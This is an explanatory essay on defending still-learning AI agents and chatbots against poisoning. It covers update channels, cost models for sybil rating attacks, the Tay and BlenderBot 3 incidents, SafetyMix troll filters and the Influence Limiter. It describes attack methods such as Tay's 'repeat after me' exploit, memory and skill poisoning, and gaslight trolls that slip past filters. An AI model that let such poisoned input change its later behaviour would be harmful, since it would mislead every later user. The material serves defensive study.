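# Making it costly to teach a deployed, still-learning AI agent harmful behaviour

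## How a released agent keeps learning, and what an attack on that learning costs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and traditionally they stopped before release. Some agents now keep learning after release from users' ratings, conversations, web pages and records of their own past work. Anyone who can supply such material can try to teach the agent something harmful, which security researchers call poisoning. A crowd of users did this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

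Nobody has a general proof that a defence will stop attackers from teaching a deployed agent harmful behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its classification of attacks on machine learning that the algorithms in wide use lack the security proofs on which modern cryptography often relies. A defence therefore has to be judged by how many resources it forces an attacker to use and how much it reduces the agent's ability to learn from honest people.

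### Frozen models and update channels

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that a language model is usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. Because the model is frozen, the public receives the same model that testers examined, and the results hold until the next version. The post then imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, programmers are using a version of CodeBot that nobody has tested.

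A model with frozen weights still adapts within a conversation, because the earlier turns are part of its input, but that adaptation disappears when the session closes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish it from two kinds of learning that last: writing to an outside store that later sessions can read, and changing the system's parameters. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn on the job, puts both lasting kinds in one line:

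(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the agent stores outside the weights, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. Online learning means running U on a stream of new data while the system is in use. Continual learning is the broader ability to keep and reuse what the agent picks up. An outsider without access to the developer's machines can supply part of e but cannot edit θ, s or U.

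An update channel is a route by which experience changes an agent's later behaviour. One channel is the model's weights. If customers keep giving a thumbs-up to short answers and the developer trains on those ratings, the assistant starts giving everyone shorter answers. Another is persistent memory, which is text or records that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. For example, a travel assistant notes that a customer never flies overnight and avoids overnight flights when booking for them next spring. A third is skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent writes from past work. An office agent that has worked out how to file an expense claim writes down the steps and follows them next month. *SkillJack* (2026), a study of attacks on skills, separates them from memory because the attack targets the step where experience is turned into a procedure, whereas memory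 poisoning takes effect when the agent retrieves a bad record.

The remaining channel is learned filters, such as a mail program that blocks more of whatever its users mark as junk. Agents can also have such filters. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) is about a defence that writes its own security rules after observing a harmful run. The attacker carries out a real attack that prompts the defence to write a bad rule, without ever touching the stored rules. The bad rule may keep stopping the original attack while causing a lasting failure of availability.

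Products already combine these channels. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, both agents, have built-in workflows for memory and skills. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a tool, still in preview in November 2026, that uses records of an agent's live work to propose changes to its instructions, skills and model.

Some channels are easier for an owner to repair than others. An owner can simply delete a harmful document, but according to the Oxford post, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The owner can instead roll the agent back to an earlier state, but this also erases the legitimate lessons it has learned since.

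### Poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to produce output its developer has restricted. A prompt injection is text, often in a web page or document, that an agent follows as though it were a legitimate instruction. Both can do serious damage, but their effects can end with the conversation. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) formalises the difference between agents that carry changes into the next session and those that don't. It represents an agent's state as S = (θ, M), where θ is its weights and M its memory, and the contents of a session as C. A static agent's state is the same before and after a session, while a self-evolving agent starts its next session in the state F(S, C), where whatever the attacker placed in C may persist.

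An instruction hidden on a web page is an ordinary prompt injection if the agent obeys it and starts afresh the next day, but the same instruction becomes poisoning if the agent saves it in its notes and retrieves it a week later for someone else. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from OWASP, a body that catalogues software security risks, also traces the problem to agents that carry untrusted input forward.

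NIST instead sorts attacks by stage, with poisoning at training time and prompt injection at deployment. That works well for a model with a separate training phase, but an agent that learns in use is in both stages at once, and text in its memory may never pass through training. For such an agent, it is better to define poisoning by its persistence, as an attack that changes behaviour for later users or in later sessions. Persistence also explains why poisoning can be worth more to an attacker than a jailbreak, because a successful jailbreak affects one conversation, while poisoning a shared model once reaches everyone who uses it afterwards.

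### What the attacker pays and what honest users pay

Attacker cost means the examples, share of the data, accounts, time, money and knowledge of the system that an attack needs. An attacker can partly substitute one of these for another, since money buys accounts and taking more time can make up for supplying less data.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes a result by Kearns and Li that a learner can generally keep its error rate within ε only if the attacker's share of the training data stays below ε/(1 + ε), which is ε bad examples for every honest one. With a tolerated error of 5%, the limit is five bad examples per hundred honest ones, so an attacker needs more bad examples when the system learns from more honest ones.

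NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, from white-box (everything) through gray-box to black-box (almost nothing). Barreno and colleagues follow standard security practice and assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. This is sensible when estimating how hard a defence makes an attack, because any difficulty that depends on secrecy can disappear if the secret leaks.

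Usefulness cost is the loss a defence causes honest users through rejected lessons, slower adaptation and lower performance. According to Barreno and colleagues, a learner that relies more on what its designers already know is harder for an attacker to manipulate, but legitimate data also influences it less. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds this trade-off sharper for memory than for any other part of an agent.

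*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a memory that penalises entries whose provenance (the record of where learned material came from) is doubtful. Task accuracy was best with a penalty weight of about 1 and declined beyond 4, where the penalty began to remove useful memories.

A defence multiplies the attacker's cost by a factor A, and the time honest users need to teach the agent the same lesson by a factor H. The aim is therefore to make A many times H.

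### An attack that needs 500 ratings

Consider an invented shopping assistant that a retailer retrains every week on customers' ratings. An attacker wants it to recommend a fraudulent repair firm, and 500 rated conversations will do it. A script produces each conversation for 2 cents. Registering an account costs 10 cents, and one account can rate 50 conversations a week. The bill is

cost = n·c + (n/k)·(a + h)

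where n is the number of conversations, c the price of each, k the number of ratings that count per account, a the price of registering an account and h the price of giving it a good history. With free accounts h is zero, and the attacker needs ten accounts and 11 dollars. Security researchers call such accounts, many of them secretly run by one attacker, sybil accounts.

Now suppose the retailer counts ratings only from accounts with a week of good history, which costs the attacker 3 dollars per account to fake. Or suppose it counts at most two ratings per account in each weekly round. Suppose also that three in ten honest ratings come from new accounts, and that one in four honest ratings exceeds the cap, for new and old accounts alike.

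| Rule | Accounts needed | Bill (dollars) | Wait before attacking | Honest ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | None | 100% |
| Week of good history | 10 | 41 | 7 days | 70% |
| Cap of two ratings | 250 | 35 | None | 75% |
| Both | 250 | 785 | 7 days | 52.5% |

The history rule changes h and adds only one week, because all the accounts can age at the same time. The cap changes k and hence the number of accounts. Either rule alone leaves the attack very cheap. Their effects multiply when combined, because the attacker has to buy a history for each of 250 accounts. The attacker's bill rises 71-fold, while honest users need about 1.9 times as long to teach the same lesson, so A/H is roughly 37.

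That figure makes the defence look stronger than it is in two ways. First, the cap applies per round. If lessons add up across rounds, ten aged accounts can submit 20 ratings a round and finish in 25 rounds for 41 dollars. This takes about six months with weekly retraining, but only a little over five days with a new version every five hours, a pace the coding tool Cursor has reached.

The other is that 500 bad ratings may have been enough only because they equalled 5% of the 10,000 honest ones. The two rules discard many honest ratings, leaving 5,250, so an attacker would need only 263 bad ratings to reach the same proportion, and the cost would fall from 785 dollars to about 414.

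### How the bill grows with the change sought

The example fixed the size of the change, but an attacker may want a larger one. Defences differ a great deal in how the resources needed for an attack vary with the size of the change.

In the simplest case, the cost of an attack grows in proportion to how much it changes the system. If each accepted example can move the system by one small fixed step, twice the change takes twice the examples. Account rules like the retailer's make each step more expensive, but the total cost still grows in proportion to the change.

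Cost can also grow exponentially. Barreno and colleagues analyse a simple detector that treats as normal everything inside a sphere of fixed radius, centred on the average of its past data. It retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker wants to drag the sphere until it covers some forbidden point, and the best method is to place each new example on the sphere's edge, in the direction of the goal. With N honest points already in the average, the first such example moves the centre by 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(N + 2), and so on, since every example adds weight that later ones have to shift. The sum of m such steps is at most ln(1 + m/N), so moving the centre by D radii takes

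m ≥ N(e^D − 1)

examples. With 1,000 honest points, one radius costs at least 1,718 examples, two radii 6,389 and three radii 19,086. Haste makes matters worse for the attacker: in a single round of retraining, no number of examples moves the centre by a full radius. All of this depends on the detector keeping its old data. One that forgets in order to keep up with a changing world gives up the accumulated weight.

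The remaining possibility is that a limit on what an attack can achieve puts the harmful change out of reach at any cost. *Forget to Improve* tested a memory that scored entries only by usefulness, and injected entries succeeded about 80% of the time, whatever the attacker's budget. When the score also included provenance, every injected entry fell below the trust threshold and success dropped to zero, so adding more entries of the same kind would not have helped. This limit applies only to that route into the memory, and an attacker who finds another route again faces a finite cost.

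### Bounded and unbounded updates

For an agent as a whole, the natural limit is on how far it can drift from the version that testers examined. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates bounded if they keep the agent within some distance of its pre-deployment checkpoint, the saved version that went through extensive behavioural tests, and unbounded if they let it drift arbitrarily far. The essay treats the distinction as a spectrum.

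A limit on how far the agent may move from its tested version caps the total change, however many updates follow. A limit on how far each update may move from the previous one does not, because a few hundred small permitted steps can add up to a large change. Under that limit, an attacker who wants a larger change only needs proportionally more updates.

The Oxford post proposes a softer arrangement in which an agent that drifts too far is evaluated again. A version that passes presumably becomes the new reference point, so the arrangement is only as good as its evaluation gate, the tests an updated system must pass before it replaces the current one. Microsoft offers customers of Foundry, its platform for building agents, regression tests to control which updates reach the public. But Pacchiardi and colleagues consider full testing after each update infeasible where updates are frequent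 and differ between users.

A short distance does not guarantee little harm, either. A backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present, may leave nearly every ordinary response unchanged and so register as very little drift. The bound also limits how useful the agent can be. The essay suggests that some of the hardest work, such as cancer research, could still require unbounded changes to the weights.

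### Screening lessons one at a time

When a customer uploads a dataset to fine-tune a model, a filter can examine all of it before training starts. A filter can't do this for an agent that learns from a stream. The essay on continual learning warns that an attacker could present examples one by one, which would make them much harder to detect.

To see why, suppose that on some measure each poisoned conversation differs from the honest average by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual spread among honest conversations. No filter could pick out a single poisoned conversation on that basis. The average of 500 of them, though, would lie about 4.5 standard errors from the honest average, far more than chance would produce. But detecting that difference requires knowing which 500 belong together. One customer's upload arrives already grouped, whereas in a live stream the 500 come from many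 accounts and are mixed with 10,000 honest conversations. They then shift the overall average by about one standard error, which often happens by chance.

The order of the examples also matters, because the earlier ones may already have changed the agent by the time the four-hundredth arrives. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of chemistry tutoring requests that each seem harmless but gradually change what a model refuses.

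A developer can hold lessons back and screen them in batches, grouped by account or topic, though the agent then adapts more slowly. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can also check what it retained as well as what it was shown. If the agent learns by updating its weights, there is no such text to check, so the developer has to screen lessons before the update or test the agent's behaviour after it.

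## Chatbots taught by the public: Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on 23 March 2016. People could talk to it on Twitter and on messaging apps such as Kik. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record its conversations with each user to tailor its speech to that person. Microsoft had some reason to expect few problems, since its earlier chatbot Xiaoice was already talking with 15 million people in China.

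### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay stayed online for 16 hours, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*. In that time it posted more than 96,000 tweets, many of them racist or sexist. Staff could not have read them all before they appeared, because Tay was posting about 100 a minute.

The attack needed no technical skill. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay posted what a user told it to. One user turned to the game after failing to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Others exploited a feature that added captions to photographs. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in. Microsoft had given Tay some vulgarity filters, but they evidently let through a lot of text that users dictated.

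Each participant needed only a free account and a few minutes. The crowd made the incident larger, but the game worked just as well for one person alone.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in a statement called *Learning from Tay's introduction*. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Lee described stress tests before the release and blamed a "critical oversight", without specifying what Microsoft had overlooked. The company also spoke of "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Lee promised to keep Tay offline until Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent, and it stayed offline apart from an accidental return a week after the launch. As a defence, taking Tay offline eliminated its usefulness to honest users.

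### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

There is little evidence that anyone poisoned Tay, although it is the standard example of a poisoned chatbot. Poisoning would have changed how Tay answered other users. A tweet that Tay posted on command did harm because thousands of people could read it, but it did not necessarily change those answers.

Some of the offensive tweets were not repetitions. The Washington Post gives the example of a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay's reply called Hitler the inventor of atheism, although the question had not mentioned him. That looks more like learning, but there are other explanations. The association could have come from the public data Microsoft trained Tay on before the release. TechRadar describes Tay as building its replies partly from other users' statements, which would be a kind of learning, but much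 shallower than a change in the model's weights.

Changes in Tay's stated opinions are also hard to interpret. Users persistently tried to teach it to support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Tay first replied approvingly, but later sent several people almost identical condemnations of the campaign. The Washington Post took these as a sign that Microsoft's staff had intervened. If so, Microsoft caused part of the change in Tay's behaviour that day.

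Microsoft gave differing explanations for Tay's bad replies. An early statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), tied them to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* instead blamed users who had abused Tay's "commenting skills". eWeek wrote that Tay began by parroting and ended by generating offensive remarks of its own. BuzzFeed News said outright that Tay had absorbed the abuse, but neither outlet explained how this happened.

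*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) treats Tay as a real case of a chatbot corrupted through training on its conversations, but concedes that the incident yielded little technical information. It would have been useful to ask Tay the same harmless questions from a fresh account before and after the attack. Without such a record, nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of Tay's behaviour the crowd changed, or how much effort that took.

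### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot on a public website with the stated aim of learning from its users. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, cite Tay as a warning and describe the precautions. Only adults in the United States could use the site, and they could choose whether to share their conversations. Each reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a user who disliked a reply could say why. A safety classifier, a small model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, checked both sides of the conversation. If it labelled a message as unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

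Meta wanted public feedback because paid workers are expensive and talk about whatever their instructions ask for, which may differ from what real users care about. It planned for BlenderBot 3 to learn continually by training in large successive batches, and Shuster and colleagues say that the model was not updated online. Meta could therefore screen each batch, user by user, before training on it.

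In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), paid workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor, meaning off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. They judged 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. In a later Meta study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), workers rated a sample of about 7,000 user messages and found 10% inappropriate.

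Some users sent a disproportionate share of the rude messages. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and by that rough measure about 30% of participants were adversarial. Workers judged 23% of the human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others. This suggests that a sender's other messages could help a filter judge a given message.

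### The SafetyMix benchmark

Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix to test that idea under controlled conditions. The task is to train a safety classifier on messages that users have labelled safe or unsafe. The messages come from an earlier project in which paid workers wrote 30,000 messages, half the time trying to make them hard to classify. In each run, roughly 20 simulated users supply about ten labelled messages each, for a training set of only 200 messages.

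In the main tests half the users are helpers, who label ordinary messages correctly, and the other half are trolls of a single kind. There are six kinds:

- Ordinary trolls send ordinary messages and flip 80% of the labels.
- Master trolls flip labels at the same rate but send messages that are hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, so about half of those labels are right by luck.
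- Safe trolls mark everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all safe.

Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 clean messages, using balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe messages equally, so random guessing gives an error of 50%. The error was 4% with helpers only and 31% with ordinary trolls and no defence. An ideal filter that removed exactly the bad material reduced the error to 8%. The remaining gap of four points comes from having less data to learn from.

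### Filtering by message and by user

All the filters begin with a form of cross-validation. The developer splits the training messages into several parts and, for each part, trains a trial model on the others and uses it to predict that part's labels. Each message then has a predicted label from a model that was not trained on that message's label. The filters differ in how they treat a message when its predicted label does not match the user's label.

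Per-example removal deletes every message whose label differs from the trial models' prediction. A second pass cleans the small validation set, which the developer uses to decide when to stop training. The final classifier then trains on the remaining messages. This works as long as honest labels outnumber false ones, because the trial models then mostly learn the honest pattern. Removal cut the error with ordinary trolls from 31% to 19%, while keeping the suspect messages and reversing their labels cut it only to 23%.

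Per-user removal counts how often the trial models' labels differ from each user's. If they differ on more than a chosen fraction θ of a user's labels, the method deletes everything that user sent.

A hypothetical example shows why pooling a user's labels helps. Suppose the trial models are right three times in four and their mistakes are independent. Per-example removal would then delete a quarter of all honest labels. If each user supplied ten labels and the filter instead rejected users who disagreed with the models on six or more, it would reject only 2% of helpers but 77% of the trolls who flip eight labels in ten.

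An attacker can respond by lying less. Under the same assumptions, a troll who flips five labels in ten passes the filter 65% of the time, so about 3.2 false labels per account survive on average. That is the most an attacker can achieve with the filter, while without it all ten labels could be false. The attacker therefore needs about three times as many accounts to do the same damage, and honest users lose 2% of their lessons. But someone who opens a new sybil account for every label leaves the filter no history to check. SafetyMix doesn't test this because its users always supply about ten messages.

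In the benchmark, per-user removal alone was disappointing, with an error of 23% against ordinary trolls. Ju and colleagues consider it too severe, because a troll who lies 80% of the time also supplies some correct labels, which this method discards too.

The combined method first rejects the users with the most disagreements, and can use a more lenient θ. It then applies per-example removal to the remaining users. This reduced the error to 12%, the best result for ordinary trolls.

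The fourth method, soft per-user removal, never rejects a user outright. It gives each message x the score

score(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·g(U(x) \ x)

and deletes messages that score below a threshold. Here f(x) measures how well the label fits the trial model's prediction. If y is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and p is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe, then

f(x) = y·p + (1 − y)·(1 − p)

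so a message marked safe gets 0.9 if the trial model gives it a 10% chance of being unsafe. U(x) \ x stands for the same user's other messages, and g is the average of f over them. The weight α sets how much the message counts against its sender's record, and at α = 1 the record drops out. With α at 0.5, a doubtful label with f = 0.6 scores 0.7 if the user's other labels average 0.8, but only 0.45 if they average 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the first and delete the second.

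These are the error rates for each mixture of users:

| Users | No defence | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft per-user | Ideal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Half ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Half master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
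| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method is best or equal best among the four filters whenever trolls are present. When everyone is honest, it adds one point of error, which seems small. But it also deletes many good messages. With ordinary trolls, only 54% of what it removed was bad. This hardly matters for a classifier learning a simple distinction, because the remaining messages teach much the same thing. It could matter more for a chatbot meant to learn rare facts or unusual preferences, because a deleted message may have been the only one of its kind.

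### Why gaslight trolls get through

Against gaslight trolls, the filters did worse than no defence. The error was 21% without a defence and between 28% and 38% with the three user-based methods.

The filters check whether a label agrees with what the trial model learned from other people's messages. In SafetyMix the helpers send only ordinary messages, so no honest user labels a subtly unsafe message as unsafe, while the other gaslight trolls supply many such messages marked safe. A trial model that learns from this mixture predicts "safe" for the next one, which matches the troll's label, so the filter accepts it. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the bad messages.

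Per-user removal, which assesses each user as a whole, deleted 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and nothing else, yet it produced the worst error in the table. This is odd, because deleting only false labels should improve the classifier. Ju and colleagues suggest that the one-sided labels and the lack of correctly labelled examples may be part of the problem, but they leave it unsolved. The validation set may also have contributed, because it holds only 24 messages from the same mixture of users and the model that cleans it is itself misled.

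An attacker can do this with no more accounts than ordinary trolling takes, but must choose messages with some care. The natural remedy is to score messages with a classifier that the trolls did not help train, as Ju and colleagues did in their test on live data. They took 527 user messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, where the users had given no labels, and scored them with an existing safety classifier trained on clean data. The soft per-user method then identified the poor messages better than per-example removal did. The test measured only the detection of poor messages, and nobody trained a chatbot on the filtered data.

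### What user-level filtering added in practice

Xu and colleagues collected 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot 3's live deployment and used most of them to train a reward model, which predicts whether people will judge a reply to be good. The model was right 80.7% of the time when trained on the raw ratings and 82.0% of the time after per-user removal, a much smaller gain than SafetyMix might suggest.

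The filter probably helped only modestly because the public gave better feedback than SafetyMix's trolls. Xu and colleagues found that many people who were rude to the chatbot still rated its replies sincerely. They also rated less often, giving a thumbs-up to 1.5% of replies, compared with 2.6% for other users. Removing false labels can't help much when there are few of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would handle an organised campaign, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

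Ratings from paid workers helped more. A reward model trained on 22,928 of them was right 88.8% of the time, although it had about a quarter as many ratings. Adding the filtered public ratings raised this only to 89.2%. Trusted ratings cost money, but an attacker can't supply them by opening accounts on the public site.

The study also tested learning by imitating users, which people usually attribute to Tay. When Xu and colleagues trained a small version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate everything its users had written, the share of its replies that the reward model rated good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. When they instead trained it on its own replies, encouraging those the reward model rated good and discouraging those it rated bad, the share rose to 90.4%. The second method never trains the chatbot to copy users' insults, so an attacker has to corrupt the ratings, and rude users did much less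 damage that way.

### Asking several users about the same message

SafetyMix's filters depend on honest users agreeing with one another, so they can fail when trolls are in the majority and coordinate. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes a method borrowed from essay grading. Several users rate each message, and a statistical technique called latent class analysis infers the true labels from the pattern of agreement among the ratings, without using the text of the messages.

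The technique assumes that every message belongs to one of two groups, A and B. Each user has some probability of marking a message safe if it is in A, and another if it is in B. An algorithm estimates these probabilities, along with the size of each group, by looking for the values that best explain all the ratings together. It then calculates which group each message probably belongs to:

P(A | ratings) = π_A·∏P(rᵤ | A) / [π_A·∏P(rᵤ | A) + π_B·∏P(rᵤ | B)]

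where π_A and π_B are the shares of messages in each group, rᵤ is user u's rating, and the product runs over everyone who rated the message.

Suppose that 70% of messages are in group A and the rest are in group B. User 1 marks 91% of the messages in A safe, but only 14% of those in B. User 2 marks 65% of the messages in A unsafe, but only 27% of those in B. If user 1 marks a message safe and user 2 marks it unsafe, the two terms are 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.65 = 0.414 for A and 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.27 = 0.011 for B, so the probability that the message is in A is about 97%. If A is the safe group, user 2 is a troll whose false rating has made the correct answer more certain, because a user who reliably lies is as informative as one who reliably tells the truth.

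But the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which group of messages is safe. Swapping the groups' names makes user 1 the troll and user 2 the helper, and the data fit exactly as well. To choose between the two, Ilagan assumes that most messages are safe and labels the larger group safe. This is reasonable for ratings of the chatbot's own replies, since any decent chatbot produces mostly safe ones. The assumption could fail in a small batch. It could also fail if attackers can flood the system with unsafe messages for others to rate, so the developer has to control which messages go out for rating.

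Ilagan tested the method with 50 simulated users and 200 real messages, each rated by five users chosen at random. Trolls made up 50% or 90% of the users and gave false labels 80% or 95% of the time. When 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, latent class analysis recovered the true labels with high accuracy and beat a simple majority vote, which that many trolls can easily win. The method became very inaccurate, and sometimes did worse than the vote, when the same proportion of trolls answered at random. A majority of attackers who consistently gave false labels to teach a particular lesson would therefore fail, though they could still stop the system from learning anything by answering at random.

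The method gives each user one error rate for safe messages and another for unsafe ones, whatever the subject. Trolls could exploit this by rating honestly on every subject except one and lying together about that one. Their good record would make their false ratings more credible. The experiments did not test this weakness.

Honest users also have to do more work. Each person in Ilagan's experiment rated about 20 messages, which Ilagan estimates is five times as many as cross-validation would need. Users may also object to strangers reading their conversations. The method needs at least twice as many messages as users, and it can't use ratings from anyone who always gives the same answer. Excluding these people removes trolls who mark everything safe, but the calculation becomes impossible if there are too many of them. However, the method doesn't need expensive hardware. Ilagan lacked the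 computing power to run SafetyMix's filters alongside it, so nobody has compared the two directly.

### Newer chatbots

These results are historical, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the benchmark on a current language model. The SafetyMix classifier has 128 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as BlenderBot 3, and learns one yes-or-no distinction from 200 messages.

Later work on chatbots that write their own replies suggests that an attacker needs far less than half the data. Weeks and colleagues automated the attack by having language models pose as users of a chatbot that retrained on its conversations. They also found that an attacker can easily evade a toxicity filter by adapting to it. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) reported in a follow-up, *Optimus*, that the attack can work when toxic conversations make up as little as 1% of the training set.

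Filtering by user is harder in one way when trolls are rare, because the filter can reject more helpers than trolls. The invented filter from earlier rejects 77% of trolls and 2% of helpers. Among 1,000 users of whom ten are trolls, it would reject about eight trolls and 20 helpers.

*Optimus* instead flags suspect conversations by their text and replaces the toxic reply in each with a harmless one. The chatbot trains on the result, then has a further round of training that makes the harmless replies more likely and the toxic ones less likely. Because this teaches a general preference, it can also reduce kinds of toxicity that the filter missed. Cheruvu and colleagues report that the method still worked when the filter's ability to detect one kind of toxic language had fallen by as much as 85%. Honest users also lose less, since a conversation flagged by mistake stays in the training set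 with a new reply. The method doesn't consider who sent a conversation, so it makes no use of repeat offending, which SafetyMix's filters rely on.

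## Recommender systems that make accounts earn their influence

A filter that screens users by their record, like the ones Meta tested, can reject a persistent troll, but the troll can open a new account with a clean record. Recommender systems, which suggest films, books or news from other people's ratings, had this problem long before chatbots did. On the news site Digg, for example, a side market emerged where people could buy high ratings for their articles.

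One attacker can run many sybil accounts, so the cost of every attack depends partly on the price of an account. If each account can do only a little harm, an attack costs roughly the price of an account times the number of accounts needed, which is the harm the attacker wants divided by the harm one account can do. A defender can therefore raise the cost by making accounts more expensive or by making each new one less powerful.

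### What an account costs

Most large platforms send a code to a phone number when someone registers an account. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these codes. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Verifying an Amazon account cost an average of $0.12 worldwide, so the $0.10 assumed for the invented retailer is realistic.

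The Cambridge researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. So stricter registration can make an attack many times more expensive, but it also excludes honest people who lack the documents or don't want to show them. The numbers attackers buy also don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

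### The Influence Limiter

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, took the other approach and gave new accounts almost no influence. Their algorithm runs on top of an existing recommender and limits how far each rating can move a prediction. In a later summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), they compare it to a prediction market, where traders gain or lose according to whether they moved the price in the right direction.

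The system makes predictions for a target, which is either one user or a group that receives identical recommendations. Ratings for an item arrive one after another, and the system records how much each one changed the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the system can calculate whether each change made the prediction more or less accurate. It limits each account's influence on the next item so that the account can do no more harm than the net good it has done so far, plus a small starting allowance.

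With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the rule can take this form:

p′ = p + β(q − p), where β = min(1, R)

R′ = R + (y − p)² − (y − p′)²

Here p is the prediction before the account's rating, from 0 (the target will dislike the item) to 1 (the target will like it). The prediction would become q if the system trusted the rating completely, and it actually becomes p′. R is the account's reputation, and y is the target's own verdict, 0 or 1. An account with a reputation of 0.1 moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards q, and its reputation then rises by however much the error fell.

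For example, an honest account and an attacker each start with a reputation of 0.1. In every round, each rates a different new item as good, and every prediction starts at 0.5. The honest account is always right, while the attacker is right for three rounds and then rates bad items as good.

| Round | Honest account's prediction | Its reputation afterwards | Attacker's prediction | Its reputation afterwards |
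|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.148 | 0.550 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.312 | 0.608 | 0.312 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.656 (bad item) | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 0.616 | 0.566 (bad item) | 0.062 |

In round 1, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so both accounts gain 0.0475. The attacker's first lie, in round 4, raises the error from 0.25 to 0.43, and the attacker loses more than half of the reputation it had built up. The second lie does much less harm because the account has less influence left. After these two lies, the attacker has done 0.25 of harm and 0.21 of good. Further lies would bring the net harm closer to 0.1, the starting reputation, but never above it.

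### Why the damage has a limit

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake accounts can cause no more than c immediate damage in total across all items. Under mild assumptions about the attack, the Influence Limiter achieves this by giving each account a starting reputation of c/n.

The proof tracks each account's reputation, which always equals c/n plus the good the account has done minus the harm. Squared error here never exceeds 1, and moving a prediction a fraction β of the way towards a wrong answer adds at most β to the error. Since β is never larger than the account's reputation, a lie can't make the reputation negative. Harm therefore never exceeds good by more than c/n per account, or c for all n accounts together. This holds however many honest raters there are, whereas Meta's filters needed honest labels to outnumber false ones.

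Copying other people's ratings doesn't help much either. If earlier raters have raised a good item to 0.9, a new account that agrees with them gains only 0.0019, compared with 0.0475 for rating the item first.

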